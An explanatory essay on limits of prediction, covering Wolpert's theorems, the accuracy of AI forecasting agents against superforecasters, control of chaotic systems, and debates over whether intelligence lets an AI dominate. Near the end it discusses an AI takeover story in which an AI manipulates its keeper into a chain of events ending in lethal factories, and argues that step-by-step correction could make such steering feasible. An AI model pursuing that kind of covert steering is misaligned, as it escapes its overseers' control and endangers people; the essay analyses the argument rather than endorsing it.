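Every prediction machine gets some yes-or-no question wrong. Suppose a computer must answer at noon whether its own screen will say "no" at noon. Answering "yes" is wrong because the screen then doesn't say "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it then does. In a deterministic world, the state of everything at one o'clock depends on what the screen said at noon, so a question about that later state can be equivalent to the original one. The computer still fails if someone loads the correct answer into it beforehand.

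Wolpert also proved that two machines can't both predict each other perfectly if each can be set up independently of the other. For example, a goalkeeper and a striker might each use a computer to choose a side for a penalty kick. The goalkeeper's computer predicts the striker's choice and picks the same side, while the striker's computer predicts the goalkeeper's choice and picks the opposite side. The two predictions can't both be right, because the players would then have to choose the same side and different sides at once.

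Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls some of the proofs "almost trivial". They don't depend on any assumptions about the laws of physics, so they would hold even in a finite universe where signals could travel faster than light.

The limit still partly applies to probabilistic forecasts. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the simplest case, where each machine has two equally likely settings that are independent of the other machine's, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both machines can score 0.5, meaning each is right 75 percent of the time. But if one is perfect, the other can do no better than chance, because the perfect machine matches it half the time and contradicts it the other half.

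Wolpert says this proves Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense". For any particular question, there could be some machine that always answers it correctly, so the theorem doesn't rule out predicting comets or storms. It also allows for a machine that predicts a person who can't predict the machine, provided the machine has enough information and the person's choice doesn't depend on hearing the forecast.

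## Whether AI forecasters with more computing power predict world events better

Wolpert's theorems don't rule out a machine that predicts events better than people do, but they can't show whether one exists. Since 2024, researchers and companies have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on the kinds of questions that superforecasters answer. By late 2026, the best AI systems predicted about as well as the best people on questions that were resolved within a few months. Extra computation helped them reach that level, though some ways of using it helped much more than others.

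### How a forecasting agent works

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training data ends. A forecasting agent is a program that directs one or more language models to search for recent news, reason about it and give a probability. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe an agent they built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

The agent runs ten copies of a language model separately on the question. Each copy chooses a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query, until it can give a probability with reasons. Another model, the supervisor, looks for points on which the ten differ, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs more searches to settle them. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised forecast, the agent uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten. Finally,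 a formula moves the probability further from 50%.

Other agents combine different models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from Cassi AI. The agent breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model processes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

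In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an agent from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had started three assistants and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons included that over 200 viruses cause colds and that even the COVID lockdowns reduced one common type only modestly. A rival agent from the company Preseen said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%.

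Agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, but agents have already made forecasts much faster and cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### Computation spent on training

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems predict real events. Superforecasters answered its questions in July 2024. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.111 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better), compared with 0.133 for the best language model at the time and 0.145 for the public. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) note in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models tended to forecast such yes-or-no questions better.

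OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model whose training data ended before the questions opened, later scored 0.122 on the same set. That closed half the gap to the superforecasters. Newer models usually take more computation to train, but they also have better data and training methods, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested training more directly by giving small models extra practice at forecasting. One language model turned about 250,000 news articles into questions, and another removed questions that were unclear or gave away the answer, leaving about 52,000. The small models answered each question several times, stating how confident they were, and the training reinforced the answers that received the highest rewards.

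The more questions a model was trained on, the better it did on 302 later questions from other news outlets. With training, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose by 25 percentage points and overtook that of a 235-billion-parameter model. Another 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, beat a 120-billion-parameter model on a version of the Brier score, but still trailed a few larger models on questions from Metaculus. Training on forecasting questions can therefore make up for much of a model's smaller size, though perhaps not all of it.

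Over 40 percent of the selected questions originally contained their own answers. Training on unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for those answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the answers.

Models rewarded only for correct answers gave such poor probabilities that they would have scored better by always claiming zero confidence. Models rewarded only for the Brier-type score answered "Unknown" to about 40 percent of questions, because a correct answer brought little reward if the model had low confidence in it. Combining the two rewards cut that share to about 4 percent and gave the best results overall.

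### Computation spent on each question

A language model can also use more computation on a single question by reasoning for longer. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort on replayed world events. Accuracy improved up to the second-highest level but did not improve further at the highest. The model also used its search tools much more at higher effort, so part of the gain may have come from finding more information.

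Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt and news service, so they work from more similar information. In its early 2026 tournament, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 points at high effort and 6.5 at its default setting, according to Metaculus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. Longer reasoning probably helped, but each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences could be due to chance.

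Organising the work well can partly replace longer reasoning. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two agents that both used GPT-5.4, on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One reasoned and searched freely, while the other built an explicit model of the question and searched for the inputs it needed. The structured agent was more accurate at every level of effort. At the lowest level, its accuracy fell only slightly, while the free agent's fell sharply. The structured agent also ran far fewer searches at medium and high effort.

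Some of the computation in AI forecasting systems may not make them more accurate. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

Search helps mainly by adding information, which lowers the irreducible error. On 64 live market questions in August 2025, Alur and colleagues' agent had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it. Without search, it did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that an agent's accuracy generally rises as the event approaches and more evidence becomes available.

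But computation affects how well an agent uses a search engine. On the July 2024 questions, the score of Alur and colleagues' agent improved from 0.117 when it wrote three queries in advance to 0.114 when it could choose each query after reading earlier results. The search engine was the same, so the gain came from using it better. However, Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after five short news extracts.

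### Computation spent on combining forecasts

Two runs of the same model can give different answers to the same question, so agents often run it several times and average the results. The table compares the scores of Alur and colleagues' methods with those of the superforecasters on the July 2024 questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
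| Average of ten, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, moved away from 50% by a formula | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Averaging ten runs lowered the score by 0.0042. If the runs vary independently around a common value, averaging ten removes nine-tenths of the error from that variation, so unlimited further runs could lower the score by only about 0.0005 more. The remaining error is common to all the runs, so averaging can't reduce it.

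The supervisor improved on the plain average only when it could do new research. A supervisor that just read the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to unusual forecasts.

The largest improvement took almost no computation. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the researchers applied this formula, where p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one:

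ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula changes a forecast of 70% to 81%, and one of 30% to 19%. The full system, which also uses the supervisor, scored the same 0.1076, so it is unclear what the supervisor adds once the formula has corrected the forecasts. The formula can also improve people's forecasts, but the agent still scored better than the superforecasters when the researchers gave them the multiplier that worked best for them.

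Combining different systems helps only if the systems are good. Metaculus scores bots, singly and in teams, against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In early 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5, while teams of the best two to ten scored about −2. In the following season, a team of the top ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

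Most of the computation behind these systems goes into training the language models, and a few large companies pay for that training. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. The developer who won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, according to Hindustan Times. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

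### How AI compares with people

Metaculus tournaments test AI bots and professional forecasters on new questions. Ten professionals answer some of the bots' questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
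|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' latest lead, 0.26 points per question, has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could still have a modest advantage, but a 20-point gap like that of mid-2025 is very unlikely.

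The best individuals still did slightly better than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The p-values for a difference from the superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Half of the benchmark's questions come from records such as share prices and economic statistics, which give AI an advantage because it can look up large amounts of data. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on those.

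An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the contest that ended on 5 September 2026, and other AI entries came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. However, one contest with about fifty questions is weak evidence. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring cup, but another Preseen bot fell to around fortieth place during the summer. The people who enter are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

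### The 2024 superforecasters and the market price

The strongest criticism of the ForecastBench result came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and hardly updating their forecasts. The AI systems have since improved and answered different questions, and the benchmark adjusts for differences in difficulty. The company normally has superforecasters revise their forecasts and work in teams, which made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project.

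The company has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by testing people and bots in the same season, and their results also show both performing about equally well.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system can do well by copying that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a system would get by copying market prices, using the benchmark's 100-point scale, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50.

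| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models, when given the market price, did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 forecasters and found 442 significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the scores use a price from ten days later, which is more accurate and therefore harder to beat. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, and Cassi's system came closest to a demonstrable lead.

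Other results show that AI forecasts can contain information that market prices don't. Alur and colleagues hid market prices from their agent and tested it on 1,610 forecasts for heavily traded markets. It scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the agent, scored 0.106, better than either. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, the structured agent beat the market without any such averaging on the paper's 90 questions in May 2026. The set is small, but the result is evidence against the idea that AI can only copy traders.

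A more serious gap is the shortage of evidence on long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers had short deadlines. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test.

Parity may not extend to other kinds of question either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse when asked how one event would change the chance of another. Both people and AI have also repeatedly underestimated AI's own progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

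### Profits on prediction markets

One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch started with $100,000 there and gained 6 percent between June and September 2026. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is a selected case and partly luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large.

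An AI forecaster's profit in prediction markets could come from speed as much as accuracy. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and hours more to work out a better probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week, so it could make a large profit even if a skilled person would have given the same probabilities. The developer of one such system told Alexander that he could not repeat his gain, because his system had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

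*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with Preseen, argues that this speed also improves accuracy. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, such an agent can do research that would take the writer a week. This supports Sotala's argument that a fast machine could consider more evidence than a person has time for.

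### When more capable models forecast worse

More capable models don't always make better forecasts. Merrill and colleagues tested up to 30 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as infections in an epidemic. They ranked the models by an index of general ability and by forecast accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast less accurately.

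In one test, researchers gave the models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and had them forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 when the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth, followed by the same kind of fall. The sudden fall alone therefore didn't cause the negative correlation.

The same pattern appeared in 1,339 seasonal measles records from US states before the vaccine. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. The researchers also found the pattern in COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in influenza, which grows less explosively.

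The models forecast a range of outcomes, including a level that they gave the true value a 90% chance of staying below. More capable models detected the growth more clearly and set this level much higher. For example, one model might set it at 5,000 cases and a more capable one at 50,000 before the epidemic falls to 500. The standard penalty for this part of a forecast is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first model would lose 450 points and the more capable one 4,950.

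A yes-or-no question can hide the difference. If the question is whether there will be more than 2,000 cases, both models might forecast 40% and get the same Brier score. When Merrill and colleagues converted forecasts from a strategy game into yes-or-no predictions, the more capable models did better. ForecastBench's parity result also comes from yes-or-no questions, so it can't show whether the benchmark's leading systems make this error.

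Extra computation may make the problem worse. Within the Llama 3.1 family, using a larger model increased the error, as did the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. In the strategy game, the pattern was also stronger among models that used their normal reasoning.

When the researchers named the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak, more capable models again forecast better than less capable ones. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

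These tests are narrower than the work of a forecasting agent, which could look up how past epidemics or inflations ended. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had reversed. The measles records are better evidence because they cover every usable season, mild or severe. They show that the problem is not just a result of choosing data that ended in crashes, but they don't show how often it would affect an agent with access to news.

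### A plateau or a crossing point

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because trained people are already close to the irreducible error. They see chess, where AI far surpassed humans, as an exception among real-world tasks.

Alexander disagrees with much of their outlook but says he has found no decisive argument against this prediction. He proposes treating it as a test. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, the human level may be special in other skills too, but if AI goes far beyond them, we should expect it to do the same elsewhere. In July 2026, he expected the result to start becoming clear within a year and to be decisive within two.

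A forecasting test provides weaker evidence about other skills than about forecasting. Forecasting could level off as computing power grows because the future contains too much chance, and we would learn little from that about a skill such as mathematics, which doesn't have this limit.

The parity reached in 2026 fits both views. Alexander estimated that the best agents scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July, compared with 36 for professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If the trend continues, AI will pass 36 around the start of 2027 and reach about 42 by July 2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's scores on geopolitical questions should stay close to the best human teams' scores, even as the models improve at other tasks.

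The test needs many more questions than a single tournament has. In spring 2026, 99 questions gave a margin of error of 3.6 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. The human team should also answer the same questions at the same time, with the same news, and be free to discuss and update its forecasts. Many professionals already use AI for research, so the human score may rise as the models improve, which complicates the comparison.

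If accuracy stopped improving as computing power grew, that alone wouldn't show that AI had reached the irreducible error. All the agents might share a flaw, such as being unable to read some web pages, or they might all depend on the same news reports. Researchers could check by testing newer models and longer reasoning on the same stored news, then adding information to see whether it improves the forecasts more than the extra computation did.

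Two forecasters with the same information can't both be at the limit of prediction if they give different probabilities, so disagreement is another sign of avoidable error, even when the best probability q is unknown. If their forecasts differ by d, their avoidable error, (p − q)², averages at least d²/4. A typical gap of 10 percentage points between the best people and the best agents would therefore mean that their Brier scores could improve by at least 0.0025 on average, even if those scores were identical. Agreement would prove less, since both could be making the same mistake.

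AI would have a better chance of outperforming people on longer-range forecasts, because people do so badly at them. But a five-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2031. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. Researchers could then score decades of predictions at once, provided that nothing in the AI's training data revealed the answers.

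## When controlling events can replace predicting them

Someone who can keep changing course has less need for a five-year forecast. A sailor can't predict the wind three weeks ahead, but can adjust the sails every hour and still reach port. So a powerful mind may be able to achieve a great deal despite limits on prediction. But its success at steering events wouldn't show that it could predict them without intervening.

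### The pinball dispute

Heninger and Johnson argue that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because greater intelligence doesn't improve planning unless it improves prediction. Heninger made the same argument about pinball after calculating that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces. He wrote that a player can't plan a strategy that works consistently without prediction.

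Yet skilled players do score consistently. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this refutes Heninger's conclusion about skill. According to Branwen, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because of fatigue. The limit of 12 bounces then hardly matters to their scores, because they keep the ball where its motion is predictable.

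Branwen is right about skill, and Heninger nearly agrees in AI Impacts, where he accepts that a machine could outplay people by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. His calculation is still a good argument about prediction. A spectator can predict more of a professional's game than a beginner's, but only because the professional keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts.

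Some chaotic systems, such as hurricanes, can't yet be steered, but Branwen points out that people can intervene in other ways. A government could change taxes and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build homes on exposed coasts. That requires knowing roughly how often hurricanes strike, but not when the next one will come.

### Why frequent corrections need only a short horizon

Suppose an error in Heninger's pinball machine grows exactly fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at 0.1 mm, a forecast lasts only about three bounces. Now suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm after every bounce, and a device nudges it precisely to cancel whatever error the camera detects. An undetected error of up to 0.1 mm remains and grows to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the camera measures again. The error never gets any larger, even after a million bounces. In general,

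largest error = measurement error × growth between corrections

The device could also correct the ball every third bounce, but correcting it only every fourth bounce would be too late. The forecast horizon limits how long a controller can wait between corrections, but not how long it can stay in control.

Branwen describes faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention as substitutes for one another. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple control systems can contain it because they react very quickly.

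Some unstable systems can be controlled without a forecast. A rigid pendulum standing upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance. In 1951 the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained how vibrating its pivot rapidly up and down can keep it upright. Accelerating the pivot upwards pushes a leaning pendulum further over, and accelerating it downwards hard enough pushes the pendulum back towards upright. The pendulum leans slightly more while the pivot is accelerating downwards, so the push back is a little stronger than the push over.

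For small tilts, this works if the pivot's top speed exceeds √(2gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. A 10 cm pendulum with its weight at the end needs about 45 vibrations per second if the pivot moves 5 mm either way. The motor works without any measurement or prediction of the pendulum's motion, but someone had to understand the physics to choose the right vibration.

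### Steering chaos with tiny nudges

Without the vibration, Kapitza's pendulum is unstable but not chaotic. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems. Such a system has many repeating patterns. If it started exactly on one, it would follow it forever, but any small error carries it away. The controller chooses a pattern, waits for the system to come close to it, then makes small changes to an adjustable setting to keep the system there. Past measurements can show how the system responds, so the controller doesn't need to know its equations.

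The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), shows how this works. Its simplest pattern is to stay at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Any small gap between x and 0.75 doubles at each step and switches sides. Suppose a controller can change the multiplier, normally 4, by up to 0.1 in either direction. Close to 0.75,

next gap ≈ −2 × gap + 0.1875 × change in multiplier

To make the next gap zero, the controller changes the multiplier by 10.67 times the present gap. Changes are limited to 0.1, so this works only when x is within about 0.009 of 0.75. The controller leaves the multiplier at 4 until x enters that range, which happens about once every 73 steps on average. The table starts when x reaches 0.756.

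| Step | x without control | x with control | Multiplier the controller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7560 | 0.7560 | 4.0640 |
| 1 | 0.7379 | 0.7497 | 3.9964 |
| 2 | 0.7737 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 3 | 0.7004 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 4 | 0.8394 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 6 | 0.9939 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |

The controller doesn't need exact measurements. If each reading is off by up to 0.001, that error doubles before the next reading, so x stays within about 0.002 of 0.75. The controller needs to change the multiplier by less than 1 percent. Measurements this accurate allow a forecast of only about ten steps, but they let the controller hold x near 0.75 indefinitely. If the controller stops, x moves away from 0.75 within about eight steps.

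Weaker nudges mean a longer wait. If the controller could change the multiplier by only 0.01, x would come close enough for a nudge to work about once every 730 steps. Better prediction can shorten the wait, because a small nudge several steps earlier can send x into the right range. A tiny change in the starting value leads to a completely different tenth value, so someone who could set the starting value precisely enough could choose between very different outcomes. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's article called chaotic systems "steerable" for this reason.

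While the controller is working, "x will be about 0.75 at step 1,000" is an accurate forecast, but only because the controller keeps x near that value. Without control, the map is as hard to predict as before.

Real systems may also contain rival controllers. Another reader pointed out that people who can react quickly could cancel the effects of a nudge, even if they were less intelligent than whoever made it. They could also make some choices at random so that nobody could plan around them.

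A single small intervention is rarely enough to control events. Heninger notes in AI Impacts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust what they do every day. He also describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in a later conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Heninger is right that no mind could plan such a chain in advance, but an AI that could observe and correct each step would not need a complete plan at the start.

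### When short-range accuracy is worth more

Corrections are often expensive, which makes early warning useful. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied this trade-off in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). In their model, a planner chooses a number X in every period. The best choice is a number θ, which changes over time, and the planner's loss is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

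The first term penalizes bad choices, and the second penalizes changes of course, more heavily when α is larger. Because the second term is squared, splitting a big change into several small ones reduces the penalty, so it is better to start early. Each period brings new forecasts for every future period.

The planner's best choice is a weighted average of the previous X and the latest forecasts. Suppose α is 3, which is high enough that the planner follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ, and each period's losses count 5 percent less than the previous period's. By Millner and Heyen's formula, the previous X then gets 58 percent of the weight, the forecast for the current period gets 19 percent, and the forecast for ten periods ahead gets only 0.05 percent.

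A long-range forecast can still influence many later choices, so these weights don't fully measure its value. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Millner and Heyen therefore let the planner divide a fixed amount of forecasting precision among different ranges. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts beyond ten, even when changing course was very expensive.

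This happens because newer forecasts for a given date replace older ones as the date approaches. When the researchers ignored these updates, long-range accuracy often looked more valuable because there was more uncertainty to remove. But a planner with a poor forecast for ten periods ahead can get a better one later and still adjust.

A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, which might be a day for weather or three months for inflation, so four periods could last a year. The model assumes that choosing too high is as bad as choosing too low, and that the planner can't influence θ. Millner and Heyen think the model suits local adaptation to climate change but not worldwide efforts to limit it, since those efforts affect the climate. The model also doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can undo.

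People can't adjust some decisions after making them. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops a couple of months after planting, so they need a good forecast for the whole season.

These results concern how useful accurate long-range forecasts are to a planner. That usefulness doesn't determine whether such forecasts are achievable or how easy they are to improve.

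### Intelligence and distant goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence gives less of an advantage the further ahead a goal lies. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but a chief executive may wait years to learn whether a strategy worked. Events become harder to predict the further ahead they are, until a simple rule of thumb works as well as the most sophisticated forecasting method.

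Barak and Edelman accept that AI could become far better than people at processing information. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to be much better than people at engineering, but think the all-AI firm would gain little from its AI chief executive.

As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests of cognitive ability, from research by Dal Bó and colleagues. The table shows how many standard deviations each occupation's average was above the average for all the men.

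| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

The heads of the largest firms scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

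Heninger objects in AI Impacts that a trade-off between intelligence and other useful traits, such as charisma, would explain the scores equally well. A reader made a similar point in the comments on a republished copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. Choosing leaders partly for other qualities lowers their average intelligence, even if more intelligence would make each of them better at the job.

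To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose firms choose the best 1 in 1,000 candidates on a mixture of qualities, and intelligence correlates 0.25 with that mixture. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen leaders' intelligence will average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for heads of large firms. Higher intelligence would still improve a candidate's chances at every level.

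The scores for chief executives also fit the argument poorly. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as longer-range, so by their argument heads of large firms should need intelligence less than heads of small ones, but average scores rise with firm size. Large firms may attract more able candidates by paying more, which is another reason not to treat the scores as a measure of what each job requires.

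Heninger also doubts that chaos reduces the skill needed to make the best possible decision, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use. He thinks chaos instead reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. This would make a superintelligence's advantage smaller than people might expect, but not close to zero. He thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete effectively with one, since people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

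Vanessa Kosoy objected in the comments on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* that chaos theory, as Barak and Edelman use it, applies to systems that stay within fixed bounds. Economies and technology have instead kept growing. One of the two replied that a simple rule can capture such a trend, and that the rest is noise in the long run. That may be true of steady growth, but a simple rule would probably miss an invention that changes the trend.

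Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons bears directly on forecasting, but the Swedish scores show who gets a job, not how well anyone predicts. The essay illustrates the claim with a sketch of how predictability falls with time, but the sketch has no measured scale, so it can't show how many years ahead extra intelligence stops helping.

### Adapting instead of planning everything

Sotala agrees that nobody could plan for every possibility the way geniuses in fiction often do. If each week could turn out in three ways, a complete plan for a year would have to cover 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴, sequences of events. Someone who looked four weeks ahead and made a new plan every week would consider only 81 sequences at a time, or about 4,200 over the year.

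Sotala concludes that an AI could still have a large advantage by learning from new situations and reacting to them faster than people. He compares the AI to an expert game player who can't work out a winning strategy from the first move but responds to each new position better than a novice.

This argument for the power of a fast mind is better than one that depends on very long forecasts. But the advantage will be smaller if rivals also have fast AI tools, or if each action takes months to show results. It also doesn't make long-range forecasts more accurate, so an AI that made excellent decisions every week might still be unable to predict in January what it would be doing in December.
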